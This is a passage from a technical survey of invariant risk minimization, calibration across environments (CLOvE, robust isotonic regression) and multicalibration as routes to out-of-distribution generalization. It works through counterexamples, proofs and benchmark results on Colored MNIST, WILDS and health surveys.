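Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, where it reached 70.8% accuracy in the training environments and 66.9% in the test environment, compared with 17.1% at test for ERM. They also checked invariance directly by plotting the share of positive labels at each score, with a separate curve for each environment. The curves were closer together for IRMv1 than for ERM, but still diverged at extreme scores, where there were few images.

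### A counterexample with two bits

A single temperature per environment is a weak check on calibration, and a predictor can pass it while using a shortcut. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues showed this with a simplified Colored MNIST in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021). Each input consists of two bits. The stable bit disagrees with the label with probability α in every environment, and the unstable bit with a probability β that varies. Colored MNIST corresponds to α = 0.25, with β = 0.2 and 0.1 in training. With these values, IRMv1 with a very large λ gives the predictor that uses only the stable bit, as intended.

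It fails when α = 0.1 and the training environments have β = 0.2 and 0.25. Kamath and colleagues used squared loss and labels of −1 and +1, so a score s corresponds to a probability of (1 + s)/2. Let a be the score when the bits agree, and b the score in favour of the stable bit when they disagree. The slope in an environment is zero when

a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β) = a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1).

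Both sides are linear in β, so a pair (a, b) that satisfies the equation for two values of β satisfies it for all of them. Matching the terms in β gives

(b − a)(0.8(a + b) − 1) = 0.

One possibility is a = b, which gives a score of 0.8 (the stable bit alone) or 0 (always answering 50%). The other is a + b = 1.25, which gives a = 0.956 and b = 0.294, or the reverse. The predictor with a = 0.956 uses the shortcut, because its confidence depends on the unstable bit. It has the lowest training loss of the four predictors, so it is the solution to IRMv1 when λ is very large.

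Converting the scores to probabilities shows the effect on calibration:

| Predictor | Probability when bits agree | Probability when they disagree | ECE, β = 0.2 | ECE, β = 0.25 | ECE at test, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.969 | 0.723 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.301 |
| IRMv1, very large λ | 0.978 | 0.647 | 0.015 | 0.040 | 0.365 |
| Stable bit only | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three predictors give the answer that the stable bit indicates, so all are 90% accurate in every environment, including the test environment, and accuracy cannot reveal the failure. The IRMv1 predictor passes the slope check because its calibration errors cancel within each environment. At β = 0.2, it is slightly overconfident when the bits agree (97.8% stated, 97.3% correct) and underconfident when they disagree (64.7% stated, 69.2% correct). The CLOvE penalty of Wald and colleagues, covered in the next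 section, solves this case by checking calibration at each score separately.

*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) notes that under squared loss the problem can occur whenever α is below 0.1464, even with infinitely many environments. Colored MNIST, with α = 0.25, lies outside that range. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proved that, under mild conditions, a predictor that uses only unstable features can satisfy even the full IRM condition, with a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor.

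Kamath and colleagues also trained real networks. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. With the two-bit settings above, the methods did about equally well, and the networks with the best training objectives had roughly the same test loss as a predictor that always answers 50%. They add that Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen IRMv1's settings partly by test accuracy, an advantage the ERM network did not have.

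### Four variants

Information-bottleneck IRM adds a third term to IRMv1, a constant γ times the variance of the network's output. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) proposed it for tasks where the stable features fully determine the label, as an animal's shape usually does. In such tasks, a classifier can give some weight to the background and still make no mistakes in any training environment, so training error can't rule it out. But it may fail on a background unlike any in training. Among equally accurate predictors, the bottleneck selects the one whose output has the least entropy, a measure of how much information it carries. The method uses variance instead because it is easier to compute and sets an upper limit on entropy. In one synthetic test of this kind with three environments, the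 error was 45% with IRMv1 and zero with the bottleneck added. With six environments, IRMv1 with the bottleneck had an error of 43%, while the bottleneck without the IRMv1 penalty had an error of 2%.

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) describes IRM Game, which replaces the fixed classifier with the average of several classifiers, one for each environment. Training updates the classifiers in turn, each time reducing the average's loss in that classifier's environment. Training reaches a Nash equilibrium when no change to a single classifier can reduce the loss in its environment. Because a large enough change to one classifier can turn the average into any other classifier, the average at equilibrium must already be the best classifier for every environment, which is the original IRM condition.

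Bayesian IRM averages the IRMv1 penalty over several copies of the network, each with random noise added to its parameters, to avoid fitting the penalty to chance patterns in a small dataset. Pareto IRM treats the ordinary loss, the IRMv1 penalty and the variance of the loss across environments as three separate goals, and seeks a solution where none can improve without another getting worse.

### Six methods compared by calibration

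In 2024, Yoshida and Naganuma compared ERM, IRMv1 and these four variants on four datasets. On Colored MNIST, they trained each method with many settings and plotted the ECE in training against the ECE at test. IRMv1 and the information-bottleneck, Bayesian and Pareto variants had similar ECE in training and at test. ERM and IRM Game were usually much worse calibrated at test. Increasing λ in IRMv1 lowered the ECE at test, and so did increasing γ in the information-bottleneck variant. Yoshida and Naganuma selected models by test accuracy because accuracy in training and at test moved in opposite directions on this dataset. This gave the methods the advantage that Kamath and colleagues objected to.

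The other three datasets have no planted cue that reverses. Rotated MNIST has digits turned by 15 to 75 degrees in training and upright digits at test. PACS has seven object classes, shown in cartoons, photographs and sketches in training and in art paintings at test. VLCS has photographs of five classes from four existing collections, one of which is used for testing.

Accuracy affects calibration, so Yoshida and Naganuma tried to compare models of similar OOD accuracy. They stopped training when validation accuracy reached a threshold, which they chose to make the methods' test accuracies as similar as possible. They then computed the variance of the ECE across all environments, including the test environment, and treated a low variance as a sign of invariance.

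The figures below are averages over three runs. ECE is in per cent, so its variance is in squared percentage points.

| Method | Average OOD accuracy (%) | ECE variance, Rotated MNIST | ECE variance, PACS | ECE variance, VLCS | Average ECE variance | Average OOD ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.4 | 2.21 | 19.86 | 17.97 | 13.35 | 10.20 |
| IRMv1 | 78.1 | 3.61 | 23.62 | 65.99 | 31.07 | 13.83 |
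| Information-bottleneck IRM | 76.8 | 0.17 | 22.10 | 5.80 | 9.36 | 7.45 |
| Bayesian IRM | 75.0 | 1.85 | 45.78 | 12.84 | 20.16 | 11.00 |
| IRM Game | 76.7 | 4.37 | 16.73 | 6.49 | 9.22 | 9.22 |
| Pareto IRM | 75.5 | 11.17 | 6.19 | 33.50 | 16.95 | 11.45 |

Yoshida and Naganuma concluded that the information-bottleneck variant came closest to IRM's aim. It had the lowest average OOD ECE, but IRM Game had a slightly lower average ECE variance, at 9.22 against 9.36. The order reversed when each bin held the same number of predictions, with the information-bottleneck variant at 8.90 and IRM Game at 10.10. Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which was about 6 for each method on PACS alone.

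Three of the five invariance methods, including IRMv1, had a higher average ECE variance than ordinary training (ERM). Most of IRMv1's poor average comes from VLCS, where its OOD ECE was 22.79%, compared with 12.55% for ERM. No method was best on all three datasets, and the information-bottleneck variant did no better than ERM on PACS. The methods' OOD accuracies were also less closely matched on PACS than on average, ranging from 67.2% for Bayesian IRM to 76.9% for IRMv1, so some of the difference in calibration there may reflect a difference in accuracy.

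### Equal calibration error without invariance

The argument for using ECE variance is that each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy is the same in every environment if the model is invariant. Yoshida and Naganuma assumed that the model is overconfident in every bin to conclude that the ECE is also the same, and that equal ECEs indicate invariance. They needed this assumption because the ECE measures the size of each gap but not its direction.

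The combined predictor on Colored MNIST and the ERM predictor in the two-bit example both violate the assumption. Each has calibration errors in opposite directions in its two training environments but the same ECE in both, so its ECE variance is zero even though it uses the shortcut. Including the test environment, as Yoshida and Naganuma did, would reveal their reliance on the shortcut. But that requires labelled data from the shifted distribution, which could be used to measure the ECE there directly.

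The measure can also err in the other direction, because an invariant model's ECE can vary with the mix of patients. Suppose that at every hospital, answers with confidence 0.9 are right 80% of the time and answers with confidence 0.6 are right 60% of the time, so the model is invariant. Its ECE is 0.05 at a hospital where half the patients receive each score, but 0.10 at one where all receive 0.9.

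In Yoshida and Naganuma's experiments, models with equal ECEs in training and at test usually had low ECEs in both. Low ECEs are better evidence of invariance than equal ECEs alone, since a model calibrated in every environment must be invariant. The highest ECE in any environment would therefore be a safer summary than the variance of the ECEs, provided that accuracy is reported with it. A badly calibrated model may still be invariant, and checking this requires comparing outcome frequencies at each score across environments, as Arjovsky and colleagues did with their curves.

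A model that is well calibrated under shift may still rely on shortcuts. The information-bottleneck penalty limits the spread of the network's outputs, which lowers its confidence whatever features it uses. Yoshida and Naganuma suggest that the penalty works partly by preventing overconfidence. Label smoothing with entropy regularisation also discourages confident answers, and it improved calibration under shift in Roschewitz and colleagues' tests without using environments. A comparison with a temperature-scaled ERM model would help to separate lower confidence from real invariance, but the 2024 experiments did not include one.

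### Results since 2024

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, measured accuracy and calibration with a larger network, ResNet-18. They added Colored FashionMNIST, which replaces the digits with pictures of clothing, and used a different test collection for VLCS. The figures are for the test environments, in per cent:

| Dataset | Accuracy, ERM | Accuracy, IRMv1 | ECE, ERM | ECE, IRMv1 |
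|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 30.9 | 64.7 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Colored FashionMNIST | 28.4 | 74.3 | 54.4 | 17.8 |
| PACS | 76.7 | 75.5 | 12.8 | 14.7 |
| VLCS | 57.7 | 58.4 | 22.1 | 22.8 |

IRMv1 greatly improved both measures where a planted colour cue reversed, but made little difference elsewhere. Different settings may explain part of this contrast. Yoshida and Slavakis set λ to 1,000,000 on the coloured datasets but to 1 on PACS and VLCS, where the penalty may have been too weak to matter much. They also used labelled test-environment data to select models, but only on the coloured datasets.

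The paper proves that a low training loss is enough to make the IRMv1 penalty small, whatever features the network uses. A large network that fits its training data almost perfectly can therefore have a small penalty while still relying on a shortcut. In the paper's Colored MNIST runs, the penalty fell almost to zero, but test accuracy and calibration remained worse than with the paper's own methods.

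The replacement penalty computes the slope for each example and squares it before averaging, so that errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. However, even a perfectly calibrated predictor incurs a penalty when the labels are noisy. One version adds the variance of this penalty between environments, and another gives extra weight to the environment where it is largest. The gains over IRMv1 were modest. The first version raised accuracy on Colored MNIST from 64.7% to 68.1% but left the ECE at 10.5%. Over all four datasets, the average ECE fell from 16.4% to 16.1% with the first version and to 15.2% with the second.

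More varied training environments can help as much as a new penalty. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) reports IRM's test accuracy on Colored MNIST with two different pairs of training environments. Accuracy was 66.8% when colour disagreed with the label in 10% of images in one environment and 20% in the other, and rose to 72.2% when those rates were 20% and 80%. A method that searches for useful environments automatically reached 72.3%.

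Wider benchmarks now measure calibration too. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) includes ECE in an evaluation of 540 training runs with five methods, including ERM and IRM. It pools the runs to compare rules for choosing which saved copy of a network to use, so its main results don't rank the training methods.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compared the accuracy of ERM and IRM on a text dataset where a cue about an actor was correlated with the label. ERM was 87.0% accurate when the cue agreed with the label, 75.9% without the cue and 57.4% when the cue contradicted the label. IRM's figures were 72.6%, 71.6% and 67.1%. IRM was therefore less accurate than ERM when the cue was helpful or absent, but almost ten points more accurate when it was misleading.

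## Training a model to be calibrated in every domain

The IRMv1 penalty can be zero for a miscalibrated model, because errors at different scores cancel within an environment. In 2021 Wald and colleagues proposed a stricter target, which requires predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies at every score within each training environment. They proved that some simple models that meet this condition cannot use shortcuts, and developed three tools for bringing neural networks closer to it.

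### From calibration to invariance and back

A classifier f that is calibrated in every training environment is also invariant across them. By definition, calibration means that among cases with score a, the share of positives is a in every environment where that score occurs. The share is therefore the same in all of those environments, which is what invariance requires.

The other direction takes three steps. Suppose f is invariant but not necessarily calibrated.

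1. For each score a, the share of positives is the same in every environment where a occurs. Call that share g(a).
2. Replace every score a with g(a). If 80% of patients with a score of 0.9 are ill at every hospital, their new score is 0.8.
3. Take all the cases with some new score b. They may have had several different old scores, but in each environment a share b of the cases with each old score is positive. The share in the whole group is therefore also b, and the new classifier is calibrated in every environment.

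The correction never raises the mean squared error in any environment, because the single prediction that minimizes squared error for a group of cases is the group's average label.

A classifier may not be invariant even if correcting its scores can make it calibrated in every environment. For example, the Colored MNIST predictor that uses both shape and colour is not invariant, but changing all its scores to 0.5 makes it calibrated in every environment, though useless for telling the classes apart.

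Wald and colleagues point out that a predictor calibrated in several environments is also calibrated on any distribution that is a linear combination of theirs, such as an even mixture of two hospitals' patients. The weights can be negative if the result is a valid distribution, which is why Colored MNIST is such a favourable test. If each image is reduced to its shape and colour, the test distribution is exactly 8 times environment A minus 7 times environment B (for the colour cue, 8 × 0.80 − 7 × 0.90 = 0.10). A predictor that uses only shape and colour and is calibrated in both training environments must therefore be calibrated at test, even though the colour cue has reversed. A new hospital's X-rays are unlikely to be an exact combination of other hospitals' X-rays, so guaranteeing calibration on real data requires further assumptions.

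### What the environment may change

Wald and colleagues state their assumptions as a causal graph and use lung cancer prediction as an example. Smoking is a cause of the disease. Infections visible on an X-ray are symptoms, and they look the same at every hospital. The marks that technicians put on X-rays are also correlated with the diagnosis, but the correlation varies by hospital. The environment, here the hospital, can affect how many patients smoke and how technicians mark the images. It cannot directly affect the label, so two patients with the same causes and the same stable symptoms must have the same risk wherever they are treated. The graph also has no hidden variables.

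The assumption about the label is the most important one, and hospitals often violate it. For example, the software at Mount Sinai counted a possible pneumonia as a positive case. Prevalence causes a similar problem, because the same X-ray should get a lower score at a hospital where the disease is rarer. Unless it can diagnose perfectly, a model that uses only the lungs cannot be calibrated at two hospitals with different prevalence. To be calibrated at both, it would have to use clues to the hospital, such as the metal token. Requiring calibration in every environment would then encourage the model to use the shortcut that the requirement is supposed to remove. Differences in prevalence are harmless only if the model's inputs include the features that account for them, such as smoking.

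### How many environments a linear model needs

The main theorem covers a linear classifier on Gaussian data. The label y is +1 or −1. The stable features have mean yμ₀ and covariance Σ₀ in every environment. The d shortcut features have mean yμᵢ and covariance Σᵢ in environment i, so their relation to the label varies. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the features, adds a constant and converts the result into a probability. By the theorem, if this classifier is calibrated in more than 2d training environments, and the environments are in general position, then its weights on all d shortcut features are zero.

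The proof starts from the weighted sum. Let u be the weights on the stable features and v the weights on the shortcuts. In environment i the sum is Gaussian for each label, with mean ±mᵢ and variance sᵢ². By Bayes' rule, each extra unit of the sum adds 2mᵢ/sᵢ² to the log-odds of a positive label. A classifier that is calibrated everywhere needs this number to be the same everywhere, so mᵢ/sᵢ² must equal some constant t. Writing out mᵢ and sᵢ² gives

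u·μ₀ + v·μᵢ = t (uᵀΣ₀u + vᵀΣᵢv), or v·(μᵢ − tΣᵢv) = c,

where c collects the terms that do not depend on the environment.

With a single shortcut feature of mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and v not zero, the equation becomes μᵢ = c/v + tvσᵢ². The points (σᵢ², μᵢ) for all environments must then lie on one straight line. If the points for three environments do not, the only solution is v = 0. General position extends this idea to many features. It requires that for every non-zero vector x, the vectors (Σᵢx + μᵢ, 1) span all d + 1 dimensions. A classifier with non-zero shortcut weights v would violate this, because at x = −tv all these vectors are perpendicular to (v, −c).

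Requiring calibration in two environments may not be enough to stop a classifier from using a shortcut. Suppose the shortcut has mean ±0.5 and variance 1 in one environment, and mean ±1 and variance 2 in another. Observing a value x adds 2μx/σ² to the log-odds, which equals x in both environments, so a classifier can use the shortcut and stay calibrated. In a third environment with mean ±1 and variance 1, the same value adds 2x, so no single weight on the shortcut is correct in all three.

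Failures of general position have measure zero, so environments with randomly drawn means and covariances would almost certainly meet the condition. But the theorem assumes unlimited data, and in a finite sample, three points close to a line are hard to distinguish from three points on it.

A greater obstacle is the number of environments. Wald and colleagues' own experiments include tumour images from four training hospitals, enough for one shortcut feature. Their satellite photographs from five world regions would allow two, and those from 13 African countries six. The network that recognised hospitals from chest X-rays used features across most of the picture. (In the special case where a shortcut's features are independent and equally noisy within each environment, calibration needs only one environment more than IRM does.)

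A second theorem concerns regression, the prediction of a number. The outcome is a weighted sum of d_c causal features plus noise, and the distributions of both the causal features and the shortcuts vary between environments. Suppose the predicted means and variances are calibrated in more than d_c + 2 environments, and in more environments than there are shortcuts. Then, again under mild conditions such as general position, the weights must be the true causal weights, with zeros on the shortcuts. Calibration thus determines the whole predictor without minimising any loss. Wald and colleagues describe both theorems as motivation for using calibration with neural networks, rather than a full justification.

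### Selecting a model by its calibration

The simplest method is to choose among models that are already trained. An engineer sets a minimum accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, then picks the model with the lowest average ECE across those environments from those that reach it. Wald and colleagues recalibrate every candidate first, because recalibration alone may fix a badly calibrated model.

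They tested the idea on 300 networks trained on Colored MNIST, 100 each with ERM, IRMv1 and their own penalty. Average ECE in the training environments correlated with test accuracy at −0.92, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty. Choosing by validation accuracy alone gave a network 85.4% accurate in training and 11.0% accurate at test. With the minimum accuracy set below 75%, choosing by the calibration rule gave a network 65.0% accurate at test.

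Test accuracy dropped sharply when the minimum was above 75%, because a predictor that ignores colour can be right at most 75% of the time. On hospital data, this limit is unknown. The correlation of −0.92 also can't be assumed to hold on other datasets, because on this one, calibration in the training environments practically guarantees calibration at test time.

*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* tested a version of the rule on ordinary photographs and measured calibration in domains the networks had not seen. Each training run saved 51 copies of the network. Among copies within half a percentage point of the best validation accuracy, the rule picked the one that did best on log-loss and a class-by-class calibration error. The paper compared this copy with the most accurate one.

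The gains were small. On Office-Home, the calibration error in the unseen domain fell from 2.77 to 2.48, and on a set of camera-trap photographs it fell from 9.10 to 8.90. (These figures use squared gaps, so they are not comparable with an ordinary ECE.) Accuracy rose by 0.2 points on average, which is too small to distinguish from chance. After temperature scaling, the two ways of choosing had almost the same average error, 4.99 and 5.00. The accuracy requirement was essential. Choosing by ECE alone picked the untrained network in 94.4% of the Office-Home runs, with an average accuracy of 2.55%. An untrained network is well calibrated because it assigns low confidence to every prediction and is nearly always wrong.

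Validating on held-out domains helped more. The researchers held out each training domain in turn, trained on the others, and used the held-out domain to decide which copy to keep. For ERM on Office-Home, the ordinary ECE in the unseen domain was 11.6% when they applied the calibration rule to familiar domains, 9.3% when they chose by accuracy on the held-out domains, and 8.6% when they applied the calibration rule to the held-out domains. The procedure required 216 extra training runs for two methods and two datasets. The result suggests that calibration on new images from familiar domains is a weaker guide than calibration in a domain left out of training.

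### Robust isotonic regression

Wald and colleagues' second tool replaces isotonic regression on pooled data with a robust version. It still fits a function z that never decreases, but chooses it to

minimise over z the largest value, among environments e, of (1/Nₑ) Σᵢ (z(f(xₑᵢ)) − yₑᵢ)².

Here Nₑ is the number of validation cases from environment e, and the sum runs over those cases. Each environment's squared error is a convex function of the values of z. The maximum of several convex functions is also convex, so standard software can find the best z.

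The formula limits the worst squared error, but this can increase the worst calibration error. Take the two hospitals where 85% and 95% of the patients with a score of 0.9 are ill, and suppose the second contributes nine times as many of these patients. The pooled fit changes the score to 0.94, which is nine points too high for the first hospital. The robust fit changes it to 0.85, which is ten points too low for the second. It matches the first hospital because illness is harder to predict there, with a squared error of 0.128 even at the ideal score, compared with 0.048 at the second.

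Neither kind of isotonic regression can remove a shortcut, because both take only the score as input. Two patients with the same score will still share a score after recalibration, even if the model based one score on the lungs and the other on a metal token.

### The CLOvE penalty

To change the features a network uses, calibration has to enter the training itself. The ECE is awkward for this purpose because predictions jump from one bin to another as the network changes. Wald and colleagues therefore built on a smooth alternative, the maximum mean calibration error of Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain (2018). For a dataset D of m cases, let pᵢ be the network's confidence on case i, and let cᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is

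r(D) = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (cᵢ − pᵢ)(cⱼ − pⱼ) k(pᵢ, pⱼ), with k(p, p′) = exp(−2.5 (p − p′)²).

The kernel k gives each pair of predictions a weight, which is 1 when their confidences are equal and falls as they move apart. If a network is overconfident around some score, the differences cᵢ − pᵢ there average below zero, so their products are positive on average and the penalty rises. If the network is calibrated, the differences average zero at every score and the products cancel. The full penalty, Calibration Loss Over Environments (CLOvE), is the sum of r over the training environments. Training minimises the usual loss plus λ times this sum.

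The combined predictor on Colored MNIST shows why the sum over environments matters. In environment A, answers with confidence 0.944 make up 65% of the data and are right 2.1 points too rarely, while answers with confidence 0.654 make up 35% and are right 8.2 points too rarely. Multiplying each gap by its share gives −0.0139 and −0.0288. The kernel weight between the two scores is 0.81, so in a large dataset

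r(A) = 0.0139² + 0.0288² + 2 × 0.81 × 0.0139 × 0.0288 = 0.0017.

The gaps in environment B have the same sizes and the opposite sign, so r(B) is also 0.0017 and the CLOvE penalty is 0.0033. On the pooled data the gaps cancel, so r is zero.

If the kernel were constant, r would be the square of the average gap, and errors at different scores could cancel, as they can under IRMv1. The actual kernel prevents this, but the penalty can still be very small. For the two-bit predictor that passes the IRMv1 check while using a shortcut, the CLOvE penalty is only 0.0007, so it needs a large λ.

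With unlimited data, the penalty is zero only if the network is calibrated in every training environment. However, the formula measures calibration only for the confidence in the chosen class, which is a weaker condition than the invariance proof requires. Suppose that 80% of patients with a score of 0.9 are ill, that none of those with a score of 0.1 are, and that the two groups are equally large. The network has a confidence of 0.9 in its answer for both groups and is right 90% of the time overall, so the penalty is zero even though neither score matches the actual frequency of illness. Constant scores can also give a penalty of zero, so CLOvE depends on the ordinary loss to keep the predictions informative.

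On Colored MNIST with the usual settings, both IRMv1 and CLOvE produced some networks close to the best invariant predictor. IRMv1 produced more of them, though Wald and colleagues had not tuned CLOvE's range of settings. They then made colour the stable cue, wrong for 5% of images in every environment, while shape was wrong for 10% and 20% of images in the two training environments and 90% at test. Most of the CLOvE networks came close to the best possible test loss, but the IRMv1 network with the lowest training objective was close to the flawed solution that Kamath and colleagues had predicted. When shape was the stable cue, also wrong for 5% of images, CLOvE rarely found the exact solution because the networks misclassified digits almost as often as the labels were wrong.

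*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) lists CLOvE and the IRM penalty among the quantities that engineers can compute on a trained model to check for invariance.

### Results on real shifts

Wald and colleagues tested the two kinds of isotonic regression and CLOvE on WILDS, a benchmark of distribution shifts from real applications. In FMoW, the model classifies the use of a building or piece of land from a satellite photograph, and the test photographs come from later years than the training ones. In Camelyon17, it predicts whether a tissue sample contains a tumour, and the test samples come from a hospital that was not in the training data. In CivilComments, it identifies toxic online comments, and the groups are comments that mention one of eight identities, such as Muslim or female. All eight groups also appear in training, so this dataset has no unseen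 domain.

The researchers first trained networks with several methods, including DeepCORAL, which penalises differences between environments in the features' means and covariances, and GroupDRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group. The researchers then applied each tool to the trained networks. The figures are percentages averaged over four runs.

| Dataset and measure | First training | No change | Pooled isotonic | Robust isotonic | CLOvE |
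|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, accuracy in the worst region | ERM | 32.63 | 33.09 | 37.19 | 44.16 |
| | DeepCORAL | 31.73 | 31.75 | 33.86 | 40.05 |
| | IRM | 31.33 | 31.81 | 34.41 | 42.24 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy at the unseen hospital | ERM | 66.66 | 71.23 | 71.22 | 75.75 |
| | DeepCORAL | 72.44 | 75.97 | 76.80 | 79.96 |
| | IRM | 70.87 | 73.25 | 73.40 | 73.95 |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | ERM | 63.65 | 76.98 | 78.99 | 80.39 |
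| | IRM | 40.61 | 68.97 | 68.92 | 68.45 |
| | GroupDRO | 71.67 | 76.20 | 78.54 | 80.07 |

By the figures in the paper's table, CLOvE raised accuracy by an average of 10.3 points on FMoW, 6.6 on Camelyon17 and 17.7 on CivilComments. The paper's text gives an average improvement of 21.5% on CivilComments, which matches none of the gains in the table. The FMoW gains are far larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of less than two points for both the original and the CLOvE networks. The Camelyon17 gains are less certain because the ERM networks had a standard deviation of 14.4 points, more than the 9.1 points that CLOvE added to their accuracy. CLOvE also reduced that standard deviation to 4.9.

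In PovertyMap, the fourth dataset, models predict a wealth index from satellite images of African countries and are scored by the correlation between predicted and actual wealth in unseen countries. CLOvE does not apply to regression tasks like this one. Robust isotonic regression raised the correlation from 0.832 to 0.834 for networks trained with ERM, and from 0.832 to 0.837 for those trained with DeepCORAL. For IRM networks it rose from 0.735 to 0.815, but the original correlation varied greatly between runs (standard deviation 0.117).

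Much of the improvement came from isotonic regression on pooled data, which ignores the separate environments. It accounts for 15.4 of the 17.7 points gained on CivilComments and about half of the gain on Camelyon17. With two classes, this kind of recalibration can change accuracy only by moving the cut-off between a positive and a negative answer. A bad cut-off can lower accuracy substantially, as supplementary tests on Amazon reviews show. Naive Bayes, a simple text classifier, was 56.1% accurate on reviews of sports goods after training on five other kinds of product. Pooled recalibration raised this to 77.5%, and the robust version to 75.0%.

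On FMoW, by contrast, pooled recalibration added only 0.3 points, so nearly all of the gain came from the robust fit and CLOvE. For CLOvE, Wald and colleagues not only added a penalty but also trained a new classifier with three hidden layers on the network's features, using labelled validation data that the original network had not trained on. They did not train the same classifier on the same data without the penalty, so we can't distinguish the effect of calibration from that of extra training. The original FMoW networks trained on images from 2002 to 2013, and the test images date from 2016 to 2018. The researchers list one validation set from the training years and another from 2013 to 2016, but don't specify which they used for CLOvE. If it was the later set, some of the gain may come from more recent examples.

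Wald and colleagues also changed how WILDS divides the data, because their tools need validation data from several environments. WILDS uses three Camelyon17 hospitals for training and a fourth for validation. They used all four for both and kept the fifth for testing, so their networks had more varied training data than those in other studies of the benchmark.

All of these WILDS results measure accuracy or correlation. Wald and colleagues computed the ECE on Camelyon17's training hospitals and found that networks with a lower ECE there were more accurate at the fifth hospital. They don't report the ECE at the fifth hospital in the paper or its appendix, and a network that becomes more accurate on a new hospital's images can still be overconfident about them.

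## Multicalibration as a route to invariant prediction

CLOvE requires calibration in a few training environments, each a fixed part of the data. Multicalibration extends this requirement to a family of groups, which may overlap and weight some cases more than others. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* to protect people from discrimination caused by systematically wrong scores. Multicalibration is relevant to distribution shift because a new population is often the old one with different weights.

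### Calibration for a family of groups

A grouping function h gives every case a weight. In the simplest version, h is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. A predictor f is multicalibrated for a family H of grouping functions if

E[(Y − f(X)) h(X) | f(X) = v] = 0, for every h in H and every score v.

If H contains only the constant function h = 1, this is ordinary calibration.

In the earlier example, half of the patients with a risk score of 0.3 are younger (true risk 0.2) and half are older (true risk 0.4). The score is calibrated for the group as a whole. But if h is 1 for the older patients and 0 for the younger ones, the expectation is 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.05, so the score is not multicalibrated for this h. Scores of 0.2 for the younger patients and 0.4 for the older ones would be multicalibrated for it.

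Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that for any collection of large groups, there is a multicalibrated predictor only slightly more complex than a description of the groups. A common way to find one is MCBoost, a boosting algorithm. It searches the family for the function that correlates most strongly with the current errors, adjusts the predictions slightly to reduce that correlation, and repeats until no function in the family correlates with the errors by more than a set tolerance.

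### Shifts in the inputs

Suppose a new hospital's patients are 80% older and 20% younger. Its population is the original one with a weight of 1.6 on older patients and 0.4 on younger ones. These weights are the density ratio w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x), where S is the source population and T the target. If each patient's risk is the same at both hospitals (covariate shift), an average over the target equals a weighted average over the source:

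E_T[(Y − v) · 1{f(X) = v}] = E_S[w(X) (Y − v) · 1{f(X) = v}].

If w belongs to H, the right-hand side is zero for every score v, so the predictor is calibrated at the new hospital even though it was built without data from there. A predictor that gives everyone 0.3 lacks this guarantee, and it is miscalibrated at the new hospital, where 36% of patients fall ill.

*Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) established this link between multicalibration and shift. Its main theorem concerns estimating the average outcome in a new population, such as its death rate, by averaging the predictions over unlabelled data from that population. A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, is enough for this. It requires E[(Y − f(X)) h(X)] to be close to zero over all scores together, so errors at different scores can cancel. Multicalibration, which conditions on the score, gives the stronger conclusion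 about calibration.

The theorem compares the estimate with propensity weighting, the standard method, which fits a model of the density ratio for each new population and uses it to reweight the source data. If f is multiaccurate to within α for every density ratio in a chosen class, its error in estimating the target average is at most the error of propensity weighting, plus α, plus the average distance between the true ratio and the modelled one.

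Kim and colleagues tested the method on two American health surveys linked to death records. Fifteen-year mortality was 27.7% in the source survey and 17.6% in the target, mainly because the source survey included more old people. The researchers estimated the target rate overall and in 12 groups by sex, age and ethnicity. The table shows errors in percentage points, and its last column gives the average absolute error across the 12 groups.

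| Method | Error, whole target | Average error, 12 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Source rate, unadjusted | 10.10 | 6.50 |
| Propensity weighting, one model | 2.37 | 2.02 |
| Propensity weighting, one model per group | – | 1.66 |
| Random forest | 1.11 | 2.14 |
| Random forest trained on weighted data | 0.35 | 2.10 |
| Random forest with MCBoost | 0.52 | 1.11 |

MCBoost reduced the random forest's error in 11 of the 12 groups but raised it from 0.51 to 2.19 points among people aged 75 and over. Unlike the weighting methods, MCBoost used only source data, so the same predictor could serve any number of target populations.

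A second experiment estimated voter turnout under artificial shifts of increasing strength. When MCBoost searched for errors with linear (ridge) regression, the estimates stayed accurate. When it searched with decision trees, the estimates were accurate if a decision tree had generated the shift but had considerable error if a logistic model had generated it, so the family of functions used in the search has to resemble the shift. Both experiments measured errors in averages, so they don't show whether individual scores were calibrated in the target.

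### Grouping functions that depend on the label

The assumption behind these results fails when a shortcut's relation to the label changes. On the pooled Colored MNIST data, the combined predictor gives each of the four combinations of shape and colour its exact frequency of positives. Its errors therefore average zero within each combination and under any weighting of the combinations, so no family of functions of shape and colour, however rich, can rule out this predictor.

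Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, therefore let the grouping functions depend on the label as well as the inputs. For an environment e, the relevant function is the joint density ratio

h_e(x, y) = p_e(x, y) / p_S(x, y),

where S is now the pooled training data. In environment A of Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label 80% of the time, compared with 85% in the pool. The ratio is 0.80/0.85 = 0.94 when they agree and 0.20/0.15 = 1.33 when they don't. One cannot compute it from the image alone.

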